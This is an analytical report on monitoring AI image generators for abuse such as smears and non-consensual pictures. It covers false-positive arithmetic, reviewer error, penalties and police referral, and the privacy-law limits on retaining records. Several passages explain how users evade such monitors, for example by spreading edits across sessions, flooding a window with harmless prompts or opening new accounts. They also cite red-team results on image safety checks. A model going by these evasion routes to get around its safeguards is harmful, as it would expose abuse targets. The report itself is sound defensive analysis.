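At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor with lower recall misses 47 more abusive series but flags about 15,200 fewer innocent users. That is a good trade-off if a flag leads to anything serious. For half of all flags to be correct at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show that a monitor is that accurate, a provider would have to test it on about 3,000 independent innocent series without a single false alarm, whereas the study of hateful stories had 55.

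The prompt-only monitor's two false alarms in 110 could both come from one story that it wrongly flagged in both languages, so they are too few to establish whether its true false-alarm rate is nearer 0.3% or 5%. In a test of 55 stories, the monitor would wrongly flag at least one about 15% of the time if the true rate were 0.3% per story, and at most one about 23% of the time if it were 5%. Neither result would be surprising, but at a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 24% with the lower rate and 2% with the higher.

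The Delft study of Grok provides a field check on this arithmetic. The base rate there was about 3%, and the reviewer confirmed 58% of the model's flags (1,526 of 2,643), close to the 62% in the table. The match is encouraging, but those users asked openly for sexualised pictures, so it may not hold for requests that look harmless.

More recent figures come from a classifier for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a case can be genuine without leading to a ban. OpenAI also estimated that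 the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would nearly double precision, but that could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Reviewing flagged series lets a provider measure the monitor's precision but not its recall, because nobody reviews the series it misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, the prompt-only monitor would leave about 981,000 series unflagged, including 27 that it should have caught. A reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged series at random would probably find none of the 27. To estimate recall, a provider can instead add test series, made with volunteers or invented people, to its live traffic and count how many the monitor catches.

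### Human reviewers make mistakes too

If 0.1% of series are abusive, the prompt-only monitor would send reviewers about 19,150 flags per million series. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 960 hours. At the 0.3% false-positive rate, it would take about 200 hours.

If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, they would uphold about 876 abusive series and 909 innocent ones. Just over half of the people they found guilty would then be innocent. With the more cautious monitor, about 15% would be innocent. Real reviewers may do worse on the hardest flags, such as the unexplained leaflet, which would fool a person too.

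Because the Delft annotators sometimes disagreed, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* warns that one annotator's judgements may not represent the others'. To make reviews more consistent, reviewers could fill in a form with separate questions on whether the picture shows a real person, whether two pictures show the same person and whether the result is intimate, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Two people should review any case that could end in a suspension.

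### Matching the response to the certainty

OpenAI already uses escalating penalties for online child sexual abuse. Its November post, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, announced new measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, the company shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

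That starting point suits child abuse material, which almost nobody has a good reason to seek, but it would be too harsh for a suspected smear. At a base rate of 0.1%, if everyone the prompt-only monitor flags were paused for 24 hours, innocent users would lose about 50 years of access in total per million series. Asking them a one-minute question instead would take about 300 hours of their time.

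The table lists six responses, from mildest to harshest. The middle columns describe the harm to an innocent user who receives the response and to a target whose abuser receives nothing stronger.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Risk to the target | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about purpose or consent | A minute, and perhaps a private detail | The user lies and gets the picture | The answer itself |
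| Decline one edit | One picture | The user rewords the request or finishes elsewhere | Resubmit with evidence |
| Stop the session | Unfinished work | The user continues in a new session | A human check within a day, with the work saved |
| Send to human review | A stranger sees private pictures | The harm continues while the case waits | A second reviewer if the first finds abuse |
| Suspend the account | Paid work, files and perhaps income | The user opens another account | Written reasons, new evidence, a different reviewer and a deadline |
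| Report to police | An investigation that no appeal can undo | Police may not act, or she may not have wanted them involved | Two reviewers beforehand, and a correction if the report was wrong |

A flag that is right one time in twenty is reliable enough to justify asking the user a question. If it is right one time in four, the provider can also withhold a seriously damaging picture until the user answers, because this is justified when the smear would be at least about three times as bad as the interruption. No automatic flag discussed so far is reliable enough to justify a permanent ban on its own. A person should review the case first, and the provider should look for signs that the monitor and the reviewer have made the same mistake, such as taking a costume designer's requests for abuse.

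An appeal works only if the user knows what they are responding to. The provider should identify the pictures at issue and the rule they seem to break, and say what evidence would help. It does not have to reveal scores or thresholds, because doing so would mainly help someone trying to avoid being flagged. The provider also has to keep the flagged series until the appeal ends so that the new reviewer can examine it.

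OpenAI's stated process has some of these features. Its *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* page, updated in July 2026, says that OpenAI "may" tell users its reasons, that users can appeal through a form, and that OpenAI will reverse an action if the appeal succeeds. The page doesn't promise a different reviewer or a deadline. OpenAI's page for Britain adds that it aims to review appeals promptly, but that complex cases may take longer. By comparison, Pinterest's terms promise advance notice of a suspension where possible, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

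A post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, shows what a failed appeal might look like. The user says they recruit security staff and pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. They say OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected their appeal with a standard message. Nobody has verified the story, and the user only infers that no human looked at the case. Such a mistake is plausible, because a CV for a job testing computer defences is full of words about attacks.

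Targets also need a way to appeal, since a provider can wrongly dismiss a complaint. Reports may achieve little. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024) in which reports of non-consensual sexual content on X led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content worked quickly. If a provider rejects Dana's complaint, she should be able to add information the monitor could not have had, such as that she never agreed to any leaflet.

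### When to involve the police

OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A user does not have to state a target, method and time. The standard is about violence, so the smear of Dana would probably not meet it, but stalking that included threats might.

OpenAI applied a similar threshold before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to a Canadian minister, the company said that its automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it found no credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply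 sorry" that the company had not told the police.

One disaster is enough to show that banning an account may do nothing to protect a person the user wants to harm, but it doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. US and Canadian law permit companies to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), so the choice is largely the company's. For most series of abusive pictures, it is better for the company to let the target decide whether to go to the police, and to answer any legal requests the police make.

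Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. The company did not say how many concerned threats to a particular person or how many led to charges. One case it cited involved cyberstalking in Florida. In another, a man in Brazil spent 54 days in custody over alleged plans to kill his son and attack police officers, which he denies. His lawyer objects that investigators received the man's questions without ChatGPT's replies. Whatever the merits of that case, a report about an image series should include the pictures as well as the prompts.

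### What companies say and what outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on image checks, but they cover only part of the problem. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 prompts designed to break the company's rules, which produced 685 forbidden images. The image check caught 87.3% of these images, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and together they caught 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, where the model can reason and use tools before drawing, it made forbidden images less often, but the checks caught only 87.5% of them.

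The card for version 2.5 reports results in a different format. In its "abuse" category, forbidden images got past every check for 1.69% of prompts with one model and 2.54% with the other. Those percentages would match two and three failures in 118 prompts, so the difference means little. OpenAI notes that none of the differences from version 2.0 in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. Neither card reports how often the checks block legitimate requests or includes a test on a series of requests.

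OpenAI says more about account enforcement for violence than for images. In *Our commitment to community safety*, it notes that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations suggests danger. Its reviewers look at surrounding conversations and behaviour over time, and a ban can extend to the user's other accounts. A process like this could handle a series of image requests about one person, but OpenAI doesn't say that it uses the process for this.

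OpenAI's largest published figure, on its *Trust & transparency* page, is 126,597 reports to the US child protection centre in the first half of 2026. An earlier OpenAI report explains that several reports can concern the same user or picture, so the figure is not a count of offenders. It also doesn't measure abuse of adults.

Google's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, allows the company to suspend access to its AI services and, after severe or repeated violations, the whole Google Account. If the whole account is suspended, an innocent user could lose years of email and family photos because of one disputed series of requests. The appeals process for account suspensions should therefore meet a much higher standard than the process for losing access to an image tool.

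X and xAI have mostly described penalties for illegal content. In January 2026, X said it removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement where necessary, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). DW reported that xAI limited image tools to subscribers to stop anonymous abuse. Later limits on editing pictures of real people applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

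Outsiders have tested some of these claims. Reuters reporters still got sexualised pictures from Grok after the January limits. The nine most active users in the Delft data averaged 34 confirmed cases each, which suggests that X acted slowly against their accounts or not at all. X could reply that sexualised pictures of adults are not illegal everywhere, or that it suspended those users later.

For OpenAI and Google, the best outside evidence is the test with hateful picture stories, in which few attempts failed. Account-level enforcement did not stop the study either, since each of the five models received all 990 planned attempts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the developer interfaces, and companies may treat research traffic differently.

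None of this shows how many innocent people the companies block or suspend, because an outsider can send test requests but cannot see other users' appeals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, covering violence and other safety issues. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of account bans.

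## What tracking intent costs in privacy

To recognise a series, a provider has to hold data about both the user, whose purpose the monitor tries to infer, and the person in the pictures, who may never have used the service. Both are safer if the provider holds little data, but Dana also needs the provider to hold enough to stop the smear.

### What each design holds

The table gives the least that each design can work with.

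| Design | About the user | About the target | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-request filter | The current prompt | The current picture | Seconds | Software |
| Session monitor | All prompts in one conversation and a suspicion score | All pictures in it | Until the session ends | Software, and a reviewer after a flag |
| User-level monitor | Selected prompts, scores and past violations | Pictures grouped by person, usually with face templates | Weeks or months | Software, reviewers and investigators |
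| Target index | The accounts that uploaded each face | A face template of everyone depicted | As long as the index runs | Anyone with search access |
| Search after a complaint | Accounts with matching pictures | Temporary templates and the photo she sends in | Days | The reviewer on the case |

Providers often hold more data than this for other reasons. Chat services save conversations so that users can reopen them, and Google keeps data from its Gemini developer interface for 55 days. If the pictures are already stored, a monitor mainly adds new uses of them and new inferences from them.

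Those inferences are personal data too. In the earlier calculation, the fifth request brought the chance of abuse to 50% for both the leaflet designer and the abuser. A user-level monitor would therefore record a 50% chance that the designer is smearing a teacher, and she would not know about the record. A correct inference can also be intrusive, such as that someone is editing their own photos to see how they might look after a mastectomy.

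*Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several sessions, recommends that defenders separate intent from what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce. This could let them infer less about the user. In Dana's case, they would record that five edits produced a realistic picture of a teacher drunk at work, without guessing why. A reviewer can check that record against the pictures, and the four-part rule requires no more information about motive.

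Nearly all the stored material would be innocent. If a million accounts each make ten series of requests in 90 days, a 90-day record holds ten million series. If one in a thousand is abusive, the record holds 10,000 abusive series and 9.99 million innocent ones.

### The person who never signed up

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. They classed 447 of them, about a third, as sexualisation or sexual exploitation. One was in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used a commercial app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls tied to the user could not have reached them.

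That is true of controls that work through the victim's account, such as age checks, warnings and privacy settings, but less true of a monitor, which tracks the person making the pictures and could in principle have stopped these pupils. Even so, a monitor would have protected the girls only if the app's owner wanted to stop the pupils, and the app's purpose was to undress people in pictures.

The point rests on this one case, since the study did not record who was harmed in each incident. It attributed 100 of the 447 incidents mainly to malicious use and 138 mainly to violation of contextual norms. Those figures are provisional, because the coders agreed only moderately on causes and had particular trouble separating malicious from merely improper use.

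Jiao and colleagues recommend that image systems verify the consent of the people depicted and restrict what the systems generate. Verifying consent intrudes much more on privacy. A provider has to find out who Dana is to verify her consent, and probably has to collect an identity document or a live selfie, but it can block requests to undress any real person without knowing anything about her. This ban works for sexual pictures, but a similar ban that stopped the smear would also block a great many ordinary edits.

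### Faces, scores and automatic decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to special categories of data, including biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. A photo does not fall into these categories just because it contains a face. The European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a regulation on scanning private messages, also applies the special categories to pictures when they are processed by technical means that allow unique identification. So a provider that stores Dana's photo holds ordinary personal data, but it probably processes special-category data when it makes a template to find her in other pictures.

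A company may process special-category data only under a listed exception. Explicit consent is one, but the provider doesn't know who Dana is, and the user can't consent for her. Another is substantial public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law. A provider could argue that grouping faces within one account only separates one unnamed woman from another. That argument is weak if the provider keeps the templates, since anyone with a photo of Dana could then use them to find her.

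The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A provider would have to explain why it needs to keep the data for 90 days rather than 30, which is difficult when nobody has measured how long abusive series last.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Asking the designer a question is unlikely to count as such a decision, but suspending an account that she needs for paid work might. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a suspicion score that reviewers nearly always follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing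 several GDPR rules, including those on automated decisions.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Under a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. If a target index held templates of 100,000 Illinois residents who hadn't signed a release, the provider could owe $100 million to $500 million.

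In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered someone in Dana's position. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook had computed a "face signature" from each one. The court said that the Act protects non-users, but Zellmer lost because the signatures could not identify him. A provider that briefly computes numbers from a face and discards them might rely on this decision, but it would have a much weaker case if it kept templates to recognise Dana next month.

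### Rules on scanning private messages

The EU's rules on messages show how many conditions lawmakers attach to scanning even when nearly everyone agrees that the material is criminal. An earlier set of temporary rules expired on 3 April 2026. The July regulation replaced them and runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). It lets messaging and webmail services choose to scan for child sexual abuse, on conditions that include the following:

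- They may not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.
- They must assess the effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority beforehand.
- They must delete data at once if they find nothing suspicious, and within 12 months if they do.
- A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it.
- They must publish their error rates every year.

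These rules probably don't cover a user's conversation with an image generator, because there is no second person in it. They permit scanning only for child abuse, so a provider that also runs an email service could not use them to check whether the user had later sent Dana's picture to her school.

The rules are also a poor template for a session monitor because they say software that scans text must be able to detect patterns that point to abuse but unable to deduce the substance of a message. A session monitor is useful only because it can deduce what the requests add up to.

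Negotiations on permanent rules were still open in early December 2026. The European Parliament insists on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, but the Council and Commission disagree, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). At least nine member states want to let providers search for known and new pictures and for attempts to groom children. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages and are due to meet on 8 December.

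### Opposite duties

Other laws push companies to look harder for abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including gender-based violence, but it forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, including harassment and intimate image abuse. They must also take proportionate steps against it, with particular regard to privacy. These duties cover an image generator built into a social network more clearly than a stand-alone one.

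A provider that deletes every session within an hour easily meets its duty to hold little data. But it will have almost no records to count if a regulator asks how many people used its generator to harass someone in March. If Dana complains in June, the provider can't find the requests or tell her whether other versions exist. Keeping everything would let it answer both the regulator and Dana, but it would also hold millions of private pictures it never needed.

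Testing a monitor creates a similar conflict, because the obvious way to check its accuracy is for staff to read real conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a detector for psychological risks in chatbot conversations, recommends testing such systems on synthetic and outside data instead. An image monitor could likewise be tested on series of requests involving volunteers or invented people. But these tests can't measure how often the monitor is wrong about real users, so staff would still need to review some real flags.

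Dana's right to see her data is also hard to honor. If she asks a provider for everything it holds about her, the provider can find her pictures only by matching her face. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, so a provider without a face index could tell her that it cannot find her. Keeping no index protects her best from being tracked, but it also leaves the provider least able to tell her that someone has targeted her.

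### What happens when companies keep records

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from outside AI. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell by roughly a fifth, although reading the articles was legal. People may fear a government more than an image company, and the study counted page views, not people. The drop still suggests that some innocent users, perhaps satirists or victims, would avoid an image generator that kept a file on their intentions.

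Surveys are less informative about this kind of monitoring. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. That result shows general distrust, but it doesn't measure whether people would accept a monitor that protects others from harassment. They might well answer differently if the question described Dana's case.

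Leaks are easier to document. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database belonging to GenNomis, an image generator, with about 95,000 files, including prompts and sexual pictures. Four months later, attackers copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their accounts. Collecting live selfies as proof of consent carries a similar risk, because a leak of the selfie that protects Dana from one abuser could expose her to many others.

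A company may also have to keep data that it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new data ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names from stored pictures would do little to protect Dana, since her face identifies her. A promise to delete a record after 90 days is therefore weaker protection than never making the record.

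### Ways to hold less

The simplest privacy protection is to erase the monitor's memory when each session ends. The monitor then misses any series of requests that spans several sessions, and *Magnet* finds that such slow, scattered misuse of text models works across topics and model families.

A provider could instead keep only a user's latest requests. Brown and colleagues tested this on biology questions split across several prompts, using a window of fewer than 100 prompts. The method worked when about half the prompts were harmful, but failed when the user mixed in so many harmless ones that the earlier harmful prompts fell out of the window. An abuser could likewise push earlier image requests out of the window by sending many harmless ones, such as edits to holiday photos.

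Keeping a score and deleting the prompts also loses information. *Magnet* reports that noisy content can fool monitors that compress a user's history into a single measure. If only a score of 6 remains from the glass and desk prompts, a judge can't tell that the later car belongs to the same story. The designer can't contest the score either, because nobody can see what produced it.

A milder option is to let scores fade over time. Suppose the user makes the first two edits of Dana on Monday and the other three on Thursday, and the logarithm of the earlier evidence halves every 30 days. With the invented ratios from before, Monday's product of 6 fades to about 5.3 by Thursday. The next three requests multiply it by 168, which gives about 894 and a 47% chance of abuse, compared with 1,008 and 50% without fading. If the gap were 90 days, Monday's product would fade to 1.25 and the chance of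 abuse would be 17%, compared with 14% if the system kept no memory of the first two edits.

Fading can also reduce false alarms. Brown and colleagues built a monitor to catch hacking tasks split among agents. Testers who attacked it found that ambiguous examples could stay in its memory too long and cause many false alarms. The team responded by removing duplicates and ranking the remaining examples by suspicion, but did not test expiry for this purpose.

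Storing a PDQ hash in place of each picture takes only 32 bytes, so a thousand pictures need 32 kilobytes, and a thief who stole the hashes couldn't view the pictures. Hashes would still link Monday's session to Thursday's, but they wouldn't link the three different pictures in a harmful set, and a reviewer can't judge an appeal from them. They also aren't completely private, because anyone who has the list and a picture can check whether that picture's hash is on it.

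Matching on the user's device keeps pictures away from the company. Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with known child abuse material before uploading them, then dropped the plan the next year after strong criticism. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* cites security researchers who argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception on every device. For an image generator, the phone could group the user's photos by person and send the provider only a label such as "person 3", so the provider never holds a face template. But an abuser controls the phone and could change the labels.

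Encryption helps less than it does in messaging, because the generator needs the unencrypted prompt and photo to make an image. A provider can run the generator and the monitor inside protected hardware that its own staff can't inspect, and release a series to them only after the monitor flags it. This would make it harder to investigate complaints about anything the monitor missed.

Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, analyses conversations in aggregate. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide individuals. Anthropic says that Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam, though no single conversation broke the company's rules. A system like this could reveal that many users have started fabricating pictures of teachers. It would not find the one person targeting Dana, because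 the minimum group size that protects users also hides a single case.

Allowing access to the data only after a flag limits who reads it. The monitor for split hacking tasks scores every request using little compute, and calls a judge model to compare contexts only when a group of related requests looks suspicious. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, it caught 65.8% of attacks while flagging 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor without the shared memory caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Most users' requests never reach the judge, but the system still has to process all of them and keep enough data to group related ones.

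A judge may be almost as accurate when it is shown less of a user's history. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors often did better with less information, and in their own benchmark a judge that read only selected quotes caught nearly as many harmful tasks as one that read everything. But the model that picks the quotes still reads the full history, so the method mainly protects users' privacy from human reviewers, who could be shown the same quotes instead of the full history.

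*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* goes further and examines only the AI's replies. For an image generator, that would mean judging the pictures without the prompts, an approach that caught fewer of the hateful stories in the *Innocent Panels* tests. In Dana's case, this design would also protect the user's privacy rather than hers, since it hides the user's words and keeps the pictures of her. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also warns against using its detections to judge particular users, which a harassment monitor has to do.

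### Is such monitoring proportionate?

Opponents of long records can point to the dispute over scanning for child abuse. The July regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, not just suspects. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* quotes a German civil-society representative as saying that the Commission's assessment gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate. Rath (2026), in *Streit um Chatkontrolle*, reported in August that an almost forgotten lawsuit against scanning without suspicion might succeed. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, civil-society groups warned in December that the final talks could bring back more surveillance.

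A monitor for smears is harder to justify than scanning for known illegal pictures. It has no list to match against, so it has to interpret what people mean. Much of what it flags would be legal, and most of its flags would probably be wrong. The people it is most important to stop can avoid it by running a model at home, but it would still record the work of the leaflet designer, who keeps using the service.

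One argument for monitoring is that Dana loses her privacy if nobody intervenes. A stranger decides what she appears to have done, and she has to find the pictures, prove that they are false and persuade each platform to remove them. She never agreed to any of this, whereas the user at least chose the service. Child-protection bodies make a similar argument about scanning. Europol's director warned that investigations would slow sharply when the earlier rules lapsed (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material, told the Irish government in December that children's safety was at risk without a permanent law (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

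The dispute is largely about how much abuse each additional record would prevent. Suppose the 90-day record of ten million series lets a monitor catch an extra 10% of the 10,000 abusive ones. The provider would then store about 10,000 innocent series for every extra abusive series caught. If the monitor caught only an extra 1%, the provider would store about 100,000. Nobody has measured the actual percentage for pictures of people, and without it a provider can't show that the record is necessary.

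Providers can get some of the benefit with much less data. Blocking repeat abusers could have prevented up to 45% of the Delft cases, and it requires only a list of confirmed violations, with no record of anyone else's prompts. The list would help less against a series of requests in which no single request is a violation.

On this evidence, a session monitor is fairly easy to defend, because the provider has to process the session anyway and can delete the monitor's record within hours. A record of confirmed violations is also defensible if users can appeal. A permanent index of everyone's faces is indefensible because it would track millions of people like Dana to protect a few of them. The 90-day user record is harder to judge.

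### Session-only or 90 days for Dana

In the table, we assume that the session-only provider deletes everything it has not flagged and that the 90-day provider keeps prompts and pictures grouped by person.

| Situation | Session-only | 90-day user record |
|---|---|---|
| All five edits in one session | Has all the evidence | Has the same evidence |
| Two edits on Monday, three on Thursday | Sees the glass and the pose in the upload, but not who added them | Has all five requests |
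| A harmful set, one picture per session | Sees nothing abusive | Can compare the pictures |
| A new account for each session | No link | No link |
| Dana complains after 60 days | Has only what it flagged | Can look for the requests and other versions |
| The leaflet designer | Forgets her series unless it was flagged | Keeps a record that looks like a smear |
| A thief copies the database | Gets the sessions in progress | Gets 90 days of everyone's pictures |

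The record helps most with the harmful set and the complaint. It adds nothing when the abuser makes all five edits in one sitting, which is the easiest way to do it. If each account has one hour-long session a day, a thief would get about 2,160 times as much material from the 90-day provider as from one that keeps only sessions in progress, because the first holds 90 sessions per account and the second holds an average of one twenty-fourth of a session.

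A provider could get part of the benefit with much less data. It could delete unflagged sessions when they end but keep a hash of each generated image for 90 days, linked to a short note of the edit that produced it, such as "glass added to hand". When the user uploads Monday's picture on Thursday, the provider could use the hash to find the notes on the glass and the pose. It could keep flagged series until any appeal or complaint is over, with the EU's 12 months as an upper limit, and log every time an employee opens one.

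If Dana sends in the fake after 60 days, the provider could use its hash to find the account that made it, even though the pictures are gone. The notes would still be personal data, and the designer's notes would look as bad as the abuser's. Under this design, the provider would also miss a harmful set made over three sessions, because without a template it can't tell that all three pictures depict Dana.
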